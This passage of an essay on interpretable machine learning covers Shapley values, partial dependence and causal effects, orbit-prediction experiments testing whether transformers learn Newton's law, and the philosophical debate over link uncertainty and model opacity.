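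But the statistical association property is too strict as a general requirement. In the staircase example, it would rule out giving either switch any importance, because neither is informative on its own, even though together they fully determine whether the light is on. Gjølbye and colleagues use an example with the same structure and count it as a success that PatternLocal assigns importance to two inputs that are individually unrelated to the outcome. Wilming and colleagues call their definition of importance tentative and leave interactions between inputs to future work.

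The criticism of existing methods does not depend on this definition. In the blood pressure example, anyone who reads "age is important" as "age is associated with the disease" will be wrong. But age does help to predict the disease when blood pressure is known, so a method that reports this has not produced a false positive. Existing methods lack a statement of which of these a score is supposed to measure.

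### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have long disagreed about whether Shapley values should preserve the dependence between inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost every purpose, because they think conditional values confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for managing risk. They object that computing interventional values involves testing the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, which can inflate the scores of highly correlated inputs.

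Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. One of their two cases is a bank that has refused a loan. They trained a model to predict defaults from a large set of real loans, ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used interventional values to rank the features. Conditional values had attributed some of the prediction to features that the model hardly used, and changing those does little to lower an applicant's predicted risk.

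The other case is finding which genes influence how a cancer responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a type of linear model that tends to put weight on only one gene in a correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they also assigned importance to genes that the model didn't use. Interventional values were more useful with a different linear model, which spreads weight across correlated genes.

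Keeping the dependence can bring the scores closer to the data, as a small change to the blood pressure example shows. Suppose a second device always shows the same blood pressure as the first, and call its reading *x*₃. The models *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₃ − *x*₂ then make identical predictions for every patient. Interventional values give all the credit for blood pressure to whichever device's reading the model uses. Conditional values give both devices about 1.17 under either model, since they depend only on what the model predicts for patients who can occur.

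The genes that conditional values highlight still need testing, because a gene can get credit merely for being correlated with one that matters. A score that is "true to the data" also does not necessarily measure an input's own association with the outcome. To measure that for age, the doctor would need the expected severity given age alone, which is 0.

### Starting from the question

Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, turn this into a general method. They propose that scientists first decide what they want to know about the target and then look for a way to calculate it from a model, rather than start with a popular score and wonder what it means. Their example is a teacher who wants to know how language skills relate to maths skills. The data contain students' Portuguese and maths grades, both from 0 to 20, and 30 other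 characteristics such as age and parents' education.

**State the question as a property of the data distribution.** The teacher asks what maths grade *Y* to expect for each Portuguese grade *x*ₚ:

$$Q(x_p)=\mathbb{E}[\,Y\mid X_p=x_p\,]$$

A straight line fitted to the two grades gives a rough answer, with each extra point in Portuguese going with 0.77 more points in maths. But the line predicts badly, with an average squared error of 16.0. A neural network that uses all the students' characteristics reduces the error to 8.9. Its individual weights are no use to the teacher, so the answer has to come from its predictions.

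**Identify it.** This means showing that the best possible model, together with some knowledge of how the inputs are distributed, would be enough to answer the question. For squared error, the best possible model *m* gives the expected maths grade for students with a particular set of characteristics. The teacher can average this over all students who have the same Portuguese grade:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y\mid X_p=x_p\,]=\mathbb{E}[\,m(X)\mid X_p=x_p\,]$$

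If no such calculation existed even for a perfect model, there would be no point in trying it with a real one.

**Estimate it.** Nobody has *m*, so the trained network *h* takes its place, and an average over actual students replaces the expectation. For the *n*ᵢ students with Portuguese grade *i*, the estimate is:

$$\hat{Q}(i)=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{x:\,x_p=i}h(x)$$

Very few students had a Portuguese grade below 8. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore added copies of the data in which they moved that grade up or down by one to three points, reasoning that students have good and bad days and that teachers mark inconsistently. The resulting curve suggested that maths grades depend on Portuguese grades only between about 8 and 17.

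**Quantify the error.** The estimate can be wrong because the network differs from the best possible model, or because the sample of students is limited. The expected squared error from using the network, *h* instead of *m*, has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_m-Q_h)^2\big]=\big(Q_m-\mathbb{E}[Q_h]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(Q_h)$$

Here *Q*ₘ and *Q*ₕ are the answers obtained from the two models, and the average is over possible training sets. Freiesleben and colleagues estimated the variance by retraining on resampled data and measuring how much the answer changed. The 95% confidence intervals were narrow between grades 8 and 17 and wide elsewhere, and most of the uncertainty came from the network.

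Retraining does not reveal the other part of the error, the bias, which remains if networks trained this way tend to be wrong in the same direction. The intervals are valid only if there is no such bias. In an earlier version of the paper, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) called this assumption strong and untestable.

A different calculation can show whether the Portuguese grade adds information to the rest of a student's record. The teacher can replace the grade with values that fit the rest of the record and check whether the predictions get worse. In this case they did, and the 90% confidence interval excluded zero. The same test would correctly show that age adds information about the disease in the blood pressure example. With enough data, two methods that estimate the same quantity will give similar answers.

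This approach avoids part of Oh and Jin's argument. The network need not work like a student's mind, because any model that makes the same predictions would give the same curve. Even a shortcut such as the posture of COVID-19 patients is not a problem if the question is only whether posture and disease are associated in the population the data came from.

The teacher could calculate the average maths grade for each Portuguese grade directly, without a network, as Freiesleben and colleagues accept. They recommend their approach mainly when scientists have a good model but little access to its data, or have already trained one to make predictions and want to learn more from it with little extra work. They also cite early evidence that more direct statistical methods may be better at standard tasks such as estimating the importance of an input. The network can help to find patterns in complicated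 data, but what it shows about students was already there.

The approach is also hard to use for images, because nobody has a general way to translate a question about a tumour into a question about pixels.

### When partial dependence is a causal effect

The teacher may want to know whether extra Portuguese lessons would improve a student's maths. The curve does not show this, since good students may simply do well in both subjects. Freiesleben and colleagues give the same warning about counterfactual explanations. For one student with a bad maths grade and six absences, the network predicted a better grade when they reduced the absences to three, but this does not show that better attendance would have helped.

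One common explanation method does have a causal reading under the right conditions. The partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, shows how a model's average output changes with the inputs *X*_S when the other inputs *X*_C keep their usual distribution:

$$PD(x_S)=\int h(x_S,x_C)\,dP(x_C)\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h(x_S,x_{i,C})$$

For example, to find the partial dependence of house prices on air pollution, an analyst sets pollution to the same level for every area in the data, leaves the areas' other features unchanged, and averages the predicted prices. The teacher's curve instead averages only over students who actually had a given grade.

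Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that this formula matches one that Judea Pearl had derived for causal effects:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\,]=\int\mathbb{E}[\,Y\mid X_S=x_S,\,X_C=x_C\,]\,dP(x_C)$$

The expression *do*(*X*_S = *x*_S) means that someone sets *X*_S to this value, as in an experiment. If *h* correctly gives the expected outcome for each combination of inputs, then partial dependence equals the causal effect whenever *X*_C meets Pearl's back-door criterion:

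- None of the inputs in *X*_C is an effect of *X*_S, even indirectly.
- *X*_C blocks every back-door path between *X*_S and *Y*. A back-door path is a chain of causal connections that begins with an arrow into *X*_S. It typically runs through a common cause, and the analyst can block it by including that cause in *X*_C.

Zhao and Hastie applied this to data on 506 areas of Boston. In three different models, predicted house prices hardly changed with the concentration of nitrogen oxides until it reached about 0.67 in the data set's units, where prices dropped. Reading this as a causal effect requires assuming that pollution does not influence any of the other inputs, such as the crime rate or the number of rooms, and that these inputs cover all the common causes of pollution and prices. Zhao and Hastie find the first assumption reasonable. They leave open whether the drop is causal or due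 to something that nobody measured.

The criterion fails, for example, for distance from the centres of employment. Houses further out cost more on average, but a model that holds the other inputs fixed predicts higher prices close to the centre. Both can be right, because being near the centre may be attractive in itself but also bring more crime, which lowers prices. Crime is then an effect of location, so the partial dependence plot leaves out the part of location's effect on price that comes through crime.

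In the blood pressure example, partial dependence is *x*₁ for blood pressure and −*x*₂ for age. Neither is the correct causal effect on the disease. Blood pressure is an effect of age, which violates the first condition. The disease is also a cause of blood pressure, which creates a back-door path between them that conditioning on age cannot block.

*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proposes plots in which changing one input also changes the inputs it affects. An extra unit of age effect would then raise blood pressure by one unit, and the prediction would correctly stay the same. But drawing such a plot requires already knowing that age affects blood pressure. The plot also describes only effects on the model's output. For example, a drug that lowers blood pressure would lower the predicted severity without curing anyone.

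Better data of the same kind would not remove the need for causal assumptions. Suppose *x*₂ is a household's rent, *x*₁ is its income, and *y* is the money left after paying the rent, all compared with the average. Employers in expensive towns pay enough extra to cover the higher rent, so *x*₁ = *z* + *d* and *x*₂ = *d*, where *z* stands for all other differences in income. The numbers have exactly the same distribution as in the blood pressure example, so the best model is again *x*₁ − *x*₂ and every explanation method gives the same scores. But raising a household's income by one unit leaves it with one more unit after rent, as the partial dependence plot suggests, whereas lowering a patient's blood pressure does nothing to the disease. An analyst could estimate all the associations without knowing which example the data came from, but to get the causes right, they would have to know that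 raising income increases the money left over and that blood pressure does not cause the disease.

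## Planetary orbits as a test with a known answer

The blood pressure example had a correct answer because somebody made up its causes. Few real targets come with one, but physicists have had an excellent answer for planetary orbits since 1687, when Isaac Newton published the law of gravitation. A planet of mass *m*₁ and a star of mass *m*₂ at a distance *r* attract each other with the force

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

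where *G* is a constant. Johannes Kepler had already discovered that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. That was enough to predict where a planet would be, but it didn't explain why, and it was no help with tides or falling apples. Researchers can therefore train a model on orbits and check whether it has learned something like Newton's law or only something like Kepler's ellipses.

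### A transformer that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran this test on a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions of the star and planets every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so the transformer could learn to predict the next position as a language model predicts the next word. The 109-million-parameter transformer never received masses, velocities or forces.

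The model's predictions were very good. When it predicted one step ahead for solar systems outside its training data, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

A network could do this by fitting ellipses, so Vafa and colleagues also examined how the transformer generalises when someone trains it further on a new task, which is called fine-tuning. In Newtonian mechanics, everything depends on the state of the solar system, meaning its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They made 100 small datasets *D*, each containing values of a simple function of the state, and fine-tuned a separate copy *h*_D of the transformer on each. They then measured how similar the copies' answers were for two orbits *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ:

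$$I(x_i,x_j)=-\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(h_D(x_i)-h_D(x_j))^2\big]$$

If the transformer had learned mechanics, this number would be high for orbits in similar states and low for orbits in different ones. But the copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and their answers often differed when the states were nearly the same.

The researchers also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force. It did poorly on the planets of our own solar system after training on 1% of the true forces. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression to look for a law in its predictions. Symbolic regression is a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. A program combines a few permitted operations in many ways and keeps the formulas that fit well for their length. Here it received the true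 masses and distances as inputs. It returned a different formula for each of five samples, including these two:

$$F\propto\cos\big(\cos(2.19\,m_1)\big),\qquad F\propto\left(\sin\!\Big(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\Big)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{\frac1r+m_2}$$

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance at all.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, but the formulas don't support so strong a conclusion. The samples came at random from a single test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. A search that can use sines and cosines will always return a formula, and if it returns a different one each time, the most likely reason is that no short formula fits the predictions. Either way, the predictions did not follow Newton's law.

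The test might seem unfair because the force depends on the planet's mass, which its orbit hardly reveals. A heavy planet and a light one follow practically the same path around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave the transformer two force values from every test system, so that in principle it only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and symbolic regression again returned a wrong formula. As a control, they used a simple method that received the true state and predicted the force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on its predictions gave Newton's law for all five samples, so the search can find the law when the predictions contain it. (The control did have the advantage of receiving the masses and velocities, which the transformer had to infer.)

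Three language models from 2025 also did mostly badly when they were given an orbit with ten force values and had to fill in the rest, although they must have encountered Newton's law many times in training. The models were not told that the numbers were forces.

The same study's results on the board game Othello suggest why a network can predict well without fully representing the system it predicts. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always predicted legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the true one. Training on the next move does little to make a network distinguish two such boards, and training on a planet's next position may do just as little to make it represent a force.

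### A network with the laws of motion built in

Three years earlier, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, had recovered Newton's law from data on the real solar system. They used 30 years of positions and velocities for the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, and a graph network, which treats the bodies as points and calculates an interaction along the line between each pair. Their network predicts the acceleration *a*ᵢ of body *i* like this:

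$$a_i=\frac{1}{v_i}\sum_{j\neq i}e_{ij},\qquad e_{ij}=-e_{ji}$$

Each *v*ᵢ is a number that the network learns for a body, and a small neural network calculates the interaction *e*ᵢⱼ. A physicist will recognise the *v*'s as masses and the *e*'s as forces, because the design contains a lot of physics:

- Bodies interact in pairs, and the same function gives the interaction for every pair.
- The interaction depends only on the displacement between the two bodies and on one number for each body. It doesn't depend on their velocities, the time, or where in space the pair is.
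- Each body's number never changes.
- The interactions acting on a body add up.
- A body's acceleration is this sum divided by its number, which is Newton's second law of motion.
- Two bodies act on each other with equal and opposite force, which is Newton's third law.
- No direction in space is special. The researchers did not build this in strictly, but encouraged it by randomly rotating the data during training.

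They also put distances, forces and masses on a logarithmic scale, where the inverse-square law becomes a straight line and is much easier to learn. Their symbolic regression could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and it received the distance as a ready-made input, so it could not have returned anything like Vafa and colleagues' sines and cosines.

The network still had to learn the masses and how the force depends on them and on distance. Symbolic regression tested over a hundred million formulas for *e*ᵢⱼ, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity had the form of Newton's law. The learned masses were off by 9.1% on average. When the researchers replaced the small neural network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. Most of the remaining error was in the masses of bodies such as Mercury and Venus, which have no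 moons and hardly affect the motion of anything else in the data.

The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network it came from. In Oh and Jin's notation, the explanation *g* was closer to the target *f* than the model *h* was. This was possible because *g* did not copy *h* perfectly, and the preference for short formulas removed some of the network's errors.

Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have found the law without these assumptions, and that nobody can discover a theory without making some. Newton published the second and third laws of motion in the same book as the law of gravitation, so the network started with a good part of the theory. The data also helped. They came from a NASA ephemeris, a table of positions that astronomers calculate by fitting a gravitational model to observations, so they were much tidier than Kepler's data. Still, the researchers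 did not give the network the inverse-square form or any of the masses, and they recovered both from it.

### What made a transformer learn the force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how much less physics would be enough. They kept an ordinary transformer and changed its training in three ways.

The first was to remove the bins. A transformer starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, and these lists don't show that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Vafa and colleagues' transformer had learned the bins' positions only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to reconstruct the coordinates from its lists, they got an *R*² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network with such imprecise coordinates would struggle to calculate distances, let alone forces, so they gave their own transformer the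 coordinates as plain numbers.

This change let small errors build up until planets fell into the sun or flew away. The researchers then added noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to recover from its mistakes. With both changes, the network predicted orbits better than the best version with bins, but it still did not learn Newton's law.

Finally, Liu and colleagues shortened the network's memory. They compared networks that could use up to 100 earlier positions with networks that could use only two. They examined both kinds with linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's activations fitted to match a known quantity. The table gives the approximate *R*² of the best probes.

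| | Memory of 100 positions | Memory of 2 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Long-range prediction | Better | Worse |

The reason is fairly easy to see from the way a planet moves over a short time Δ*t*:

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}+\mathbf a(\mathbf r_t)\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term, which contains the acceleration **a**, bends the path towards the star. A network given only two positions has to compute this bend at every step. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it, which is less sensitive to noise.

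Liu and colleagues' assumptions, which they call minimal, are weaker than those in the graph network, but they still draw on Newtonian mechanics. They chose a memory of two positions because they knew that a planet's present position and velocity determine how it moves next. Their data were also simpler than in the original test, since every star pulled equally hard. Vafa and colleagues' stars had different masses, and two positions are not enough to tell how hard a star pulls, so a transformer would have needed a slightly longer memory for those data.

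Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, think the original transformer had learned more than it seemed, and that fine-tuning removed the evidence of this. They repeated the experiment but left the trained transformer unchanged and fitted a linear probe for the force. On test systems unlike those in the training data, the probe's output correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a probe that used only the raw positions. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05, and the network's activations contained less information about speed and distance. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This could explain the poor results for our solar system, which has only one star, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues had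 fine-tuned that version on thousands of systems with different stars.

Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave 1/*r*² plus a leftover function of the distance and the star's mass. So the transformer contained information about the force, but this doesn't show that it used Newton's law. Anyone who knows a planet's ellipse and how fast the planet moves along it can calculate its acceleration. The long-memory networks that Liu and colleagues regard as Keplerian also had an *R*² of about 0.9 for the force.

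*Where Structure Enters a World Model*, by Christou, Kar and colleagues (November 2026), tests ways of adding physics to a transformer while keeping its bins and long memory. In one version, the model also had to predict each planet's angular momentum during training, a quantity that stays constant along an orbit. This improved its forecasts, even though they did not use the extra output. Another version did better than a comparable model because it calculated movements from the bodies' relative positions and motions. However, models that estimated a physical quantity better did not always make better long-range forecasts. The study focused mainly on forecasting and did not show that either version had learned the law of gravitation.

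### Do a network's internals represent the target?

Philosophers disagree about whether the inside of a network represents its target. If a model has to resemble its target in order to represent it, most networks probably don't qualify. Sullivan replies that Schelling's checkerboard hardly resembles a city either. She adopts the philosopher James Nguyen's view that a model represents its target if there is a key that translates facts about the model into true claims about the target. For example, a photograph of Barack Obama with inverted colours carries the same information as the original for anyone who knows how to invert them back. For a neural network, the key would have two parts. A post-hoc method would first translate the weights into features people understand. People would then translate a statement about those features into a claim about the target, such as that a certain pigmentation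 may be a sign of melanoma.

Sullivan's full argument in *Do Machine Learning Models Represent their Targets?* gives readers a choice. They can accept Nguyen's view, in which case networks can represent their targets, or reject it and still hold that networks help people understand things without representing them. Sullivan also admits that the right key may be unknown, and thinks that most networks offer only how-possibly explanations until outside evidence links them to their targets. The conclusion sounds stronger in the paper's conference abstract, which argues that machine learning models can represent phenomena if highly idealized models can, and in Kieval, who rejects the conclusion and describes Sullivan as holding that networks do represent their targets. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, does argue that deep learning models represent their targets,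 and that they are best understood as highly idealized models.

Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, objects that people who use a generic network have no key and don't need one. Schelling could say what the coins and squares stood for, but someone who forecasts with a generic network just reads off the output, and no accepted rule determines what the network's parts stand for. Kieval considers relaxing the definition so that any inference from one thing to another counts as using a representation, but worries that "representation" would then mean very little. Kieval also thinks post-hoc methods don't solve the problem, because even if a probe shows that a network uses information about some feature of the target, people may still not have a representation they can reason with.

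Kieval thinks theory can partly fill the gap if engineers build it into the architecture. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is designed so that its estimated distances between amino acids tend to obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour. Kieval argues that if such constraints fit what scientists know about the target, scientists have some reason to believe that what the network learns tracks real structure, even if they can't interpret it. Kieval calls this "indirect characterization". It provides defeasible support, which further evidence could overturn.

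The orbit experiments fit this proposal quite well. Nobody assigned any part of Liu and colleagues' short-memory transformer to the force, but a constraint from mechanics led the network to encode the force almost perfectly. Lemos and colleagues went further than Kieval requires, since they decided in advance which part of their network would represent the force. Generic networks are a harder case. The linear probe that Internò and colleagues fitted to an ordinary transformer is arguably the kind of key Sullivan has in mind, because it translates activations into forces. But they could fit it only because they could calculate the true forces from Newton's law.

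One of Kieval's reasons for doubting generic networks has also become weaker. Kieval says that artificial neurons tend to respond to confusing mixtures of features, but studies of Qwen and other language models later in 2026 suggest that most neurons have one main function. Networks trained on scientific data may be different, and understanding what a neuron responds to would still not give us a rule for what it represents in the target system.

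Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives the networks themselves more credit. A system understands a property of its target if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the target, and predicts reliably. Freeborn thinks deep learning systems often meet this standard but usually fall short of scientific understanding. The long-memory transformer would be a good example. It had learned something true about orbits, since planets do move in ellipses, but it had not learned the law of gravitation, which also explains the tides.

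### Targets whose law nobody knows

A scientist who did not know Newton's law would probably have chosen the wrong transformer. The usual choice is the model that predicts better, which in Liu and colleagues' experiment was the one with the long memory. They speculate that the short-memory transformer would do better in situations very different from its training, but they did not test this. Scientists would have no reason to impose a short memory and accept slightly worse forecasts unless they already suspected that only the recent past matters.

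Sometimes no training method could help, because the data fit more than one law. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give the example of an object moving in a circle. In suitable units, its acceleration at position **q** could follow either of these laws:

$$\mathbf a=-\frac{\mathbf q}{\lVert\mathbf q\rVert^3}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbf a=-\mathbf q$$

Gravity weakens with distance, while the pull of an ideal spring gets stronger. At a distance of 1 they are equally strong, so an object circling at that distance moves in exactly the same way under both, and nobody could tell them apart even from a perfect recording that lasted forever. Researchers could tell them apart by releasing the object from rest at a distance of 2, where the spring would at first accelerate it eight times as much as gravity would. Yuan and Liu prove that, under certain technical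 conditions, experiments can identify the law to any desired accuracy if and only if each pair of candidate laws gives different results in at least one experiment that the researchers can perform.

The data used by Vafa and colleagues did contain enough information to rule out the spring. Their planets moved in ellipses of many shapes, with the star at one focus and the distance to it changing along the way. But the training did not extract that information in a usable form. In practice, it may be hard to tell whether the data lack the information or the training failed to extract it. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports that current training methods for networks that model an environment also fail to recover the process behind the data, so the difficulty is probably not limited to planets.

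Astronomers can't move planets, but they can look at other systems, such as moons and comets, and medical researchers can sometimes run a trial. For a disease like schizophrenia, the harder problem is that nobody knows what to put in the formula. Vafa and colleagues supplied their symbolic regression with masses and distances, and Lemos and colleagues' network had a variable for each body's mass. Liu and colleagues point out that probes also need a list of candidates. To copy the graph network for schizophrenia, researchers would have to decide what the interacting parts are and which of their properties matter, but those are much of what they want to learn about the disease.

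The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* uses Vafa and colleagues' result to argue that neuroscientists should not settle too quickly for prediction. The result is a good reason not to assume that a network that predicts brain activity has learned how the brain works. It is weaker evidence that such a network has failed to learn a law, because the brain may not have a law that can be written as a short formula. Orbits are an unusually favourable target because they do have one, and searching for short formulas could mislead people about a target that has none.

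A preference for simple formulas could also hide small errors in a good formula. Newton's law gets Mercury's orbit wrong by 43 arcseconds per century, a discrepancy that physicists needed general relativity to explain. A search that prefers simple formulas would have little reason to give up Newton's law over such a small error. Astronomers noticed it by comparing the law's predictions with observations of Mercury over many years, and researchers would have to test a formula from a neural network in the same way.

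Knowing the answer also let Liu and colleagues keep changing their transformer until a probe found the force, and then stop. If the target were unknown, each change to the memory, the noise or the coordinates might produce a different internal account of the data, and researchers could not use a probe to decide which one to keep.

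## The dispute over what blocks understanding of the target

Researchers with an accurate but opaque model of a disease can study the model more closely or gather more evidence about the disease. Sullivan argues that they mainly need the evidence. On this view, link uncertainty, the lack of evidence connecting a model to its target, is the main barrier to understanding the target, and much of the model's opacity does no harm. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart disagree, and other philosophers have since argued that the real obstacle is something else.

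### Sullivan's argument

Sullivan disputes the view, held by many philosophers, that simple models provide more understanding than complicated ones, which would make deep networks a poor choice for scientists seeking understanding. The first counterexample is the factorial function. The factorial of 7 is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 5,040. A program can calculate it recursively, by treating 7! as 7 × 6!, then 6! as 6 × 5!, and so on down to 1. Or it can keep a running product, starting 1, 2, 6, 24. If a climate model needs factorials, its users don't have to know which method the program uses, because both give the same answer and the difference between them has nothing to do with the climate.

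Sullivan calls this kind of hidden detail an implementation black box. It matters only to people with questions about the program itself. For example, a programmer who wants to check how far the calculation has got should choose the running product.

Schelling's checkerboard has hidden details too. A person can learn from it how mild preferences could produce segregation without following the path of each coin, or even knowing whether Schelling used coins or a computer. At first it lacked evidence about real cities. Sullivan imagines researchers later tracing all real segregation to institutional racism or individual prejudice. The checkerboard would be as easy to understand as before, but it would not explain why any real city is segregated.

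Sullivan accepts that a model can be too opaque. If all anyone knew about the checkerboard model was that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out, they would learn very little from it. But Sullivan thinks people know more about deep networks, because engineers know how they trained and tested them, and saliency maps give a rough idea of what the networks rely on.

The main evidence is a comparison of three networks that Sullivan considers equally opaque:

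- The first identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs of moles, and its developers report that it does so better than dermatologists. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so link uncertainty is low. (The developers trained it mostly on white skin, and it is unreliable on other skin tones.)
- The second is the deep patient network, which its developers trained on the records of over 700,000 patients and tested on 78 diseases. It did badly on diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. The developers suspected that this was because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test did not set these patients apart. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, not just the development of disease.
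- The third infers sexual orientation from faces. Wang and Kosinski trained it on photographs of white Americans from dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay and a heterosexual person, it could tell which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. They took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation, and that gay people therefore have facial features less typical of their gender. But many of the features it used were matters of grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones before birth.

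Sullivan thinks the melanoma network provides the most understanding and the face network the least. Since the networks are equally opaque, something else must explain the difference, and link uncertainty is the obvious candidate.

The comparison shows that links matter, but because opacity is the same in all three cases, it can't rule out that opacity matters too. If three equally tired drivers take different roads and only the one on an icy road crashes, the ice made a difference, but that driver might still have avoided the crash after a good night's sleep.

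### Räz and Beisbart's reply

Räz and Beisbart accept that a model must be suitably linked to its target, but they reject the claim that scientists can use deep networks to understand phenomena without understanding the networks better than they do now.

They first object to the comparison with factorials. Anyone who knows what a factorial is can state a short rule that gives the right answer for every whole number. Nobody has such a rule for recognising handwritten digits. A standard dataset for this task has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 pixels wide and 28 high. Even if every pixel could only be black or white, the number of possible images would be

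$$2^{28\times 28}=2^{784}\approx 10^{236}$$

Most possible input images are meaningless speckle, but far too many are recognisable digits for people to label them all, so people know the correct answers for only a tiny sample. They also don't know what the trained network would answer for most images, except that it usually agrees with people on the ones they have tested. The user of a network may therefore not know which function it computes or how it computes it, while the user of the climate model knows the function and lacks only the method.

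Schelling's checkerboard isn't a good comparison either. He chose its rule, and people can reason about what will happen if they change it. A network's rules come from training and involve too many parameters for anyone to reason about changes to them in this way.

Räz and Beisbart also think Sullivan expects too much of saliency maps. Some methods fail basic tests, and any map describes a network's behaviour only near a single image. A similar image may have a very different map, so people would need an enormous number of maps to work out how the network behaves in general.

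Their main objection is that nobody fully understands why deep networks do well on new data. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that networks can memorise randomly shuffled labels, yet the same kinds of network do well on new images if the training labels are correct. The usual theories of learning could not explain the difference, and by 2021 researchers had explained it mostly for simplified models.

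If scientists don't know why a network predicts well, it might do so for reasons that would mislead them about the target. Räz and Beisbart mention a well-known medical example in which researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk of dying, so that hospitals could send them home. A neural network was the most accurate model, but a more readable model trained on the same data had learned that patients with asthma were at low risk. These patients were at low risk in the data because hospitals immediately put them in intensive care, so sending them home could have killed them. The researchers assumed that the neural network had probably learned the same thing and decided not to use the network.

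Sullivan (2022) uses the same example in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* to illustrate link uncertainty. The data recorded how patients did with hospital treatment, but the researchers wanted to know how they would do at home. This describes the mistake well, but the researchers discovered it by reading a model, and they recognised it because they knew how hospitals treat asthma. Räz and Beisbart therefore seem right that the two kinds of ignorance are not independent. People who know something about the target can reduce link uncertainty by finding out what a model relies on.

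Their hope for a better theory of networks is less convincing. They suggest that a network proven to do well on new data even in the worst case would probably not rely on spurious correlations. But such proofs usually assume that the new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. As long as hospitals kept putting asthma patients in intensive care, those patients would still have a low risk of death. A proof could therefore guarantee accurate predictions for hospital patients without revealing that the model was dangerous.

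Räz and Beisbart accept Sullivan's claim for weaker kinds of understanding. Networks can add to objectual understanding by revealing correlations and can suggest ideas for research. But they think explanatory understanding requires something close to an actual explanation. They also doubt one of Sullivan's examples of a how-possibly explanation, that the deep patient network shows how one model can predict many diseases. This is a fact about prediction, whereas a how-possibly explanation of schizophrenia would have to describe something that could cause it.

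### Sullivan's later position

The philosophers Michael Tamir and Elay Shech agree with Sullivan that some details of a model don't matter, just as it doesn't matter whether a mapmaker uses red or blue ink. But they think other details are like the connections between stations on a subway map, which have to be right for the map to be useful.

Sullivan (2022), in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, replies that whether a detail is relevant depends on what someone is trying to understand. The programming language of a melanoma network has no bearing on melanoma, but it may matter to an engineer who wants to know how the network will behave in use. Sullivan still thinks people often don't need to know how a model does its task, provided they know what the task is. But Sullivan also says that knowing which features a model relies on becomes more important when someone wants to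 understand a real-world phenomenon, and leaves open how much detail they need.

Tamir and Shech also distinguish two sources of link uncertainty. The model and its data may represent the target badly, or there may be too little evidence of an empirical connection. Sullivan welcomes the distinction and applies it to the pneumonia model, which found a real pattern, but in data that did not represent the intended target.

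Tamir and Shech disagree with Sullivan about what machine learning models help people understand. They propose that it is the relationships between features in the data, and that it is inappropriate to expect a causal explanation as well. Sullivan thinks this is sometimes true, but that scientists usually study those relationships to learn about something else. A model can lead them to an explanation even if the model itself is not one, and they then need other evidence to support that explanation.

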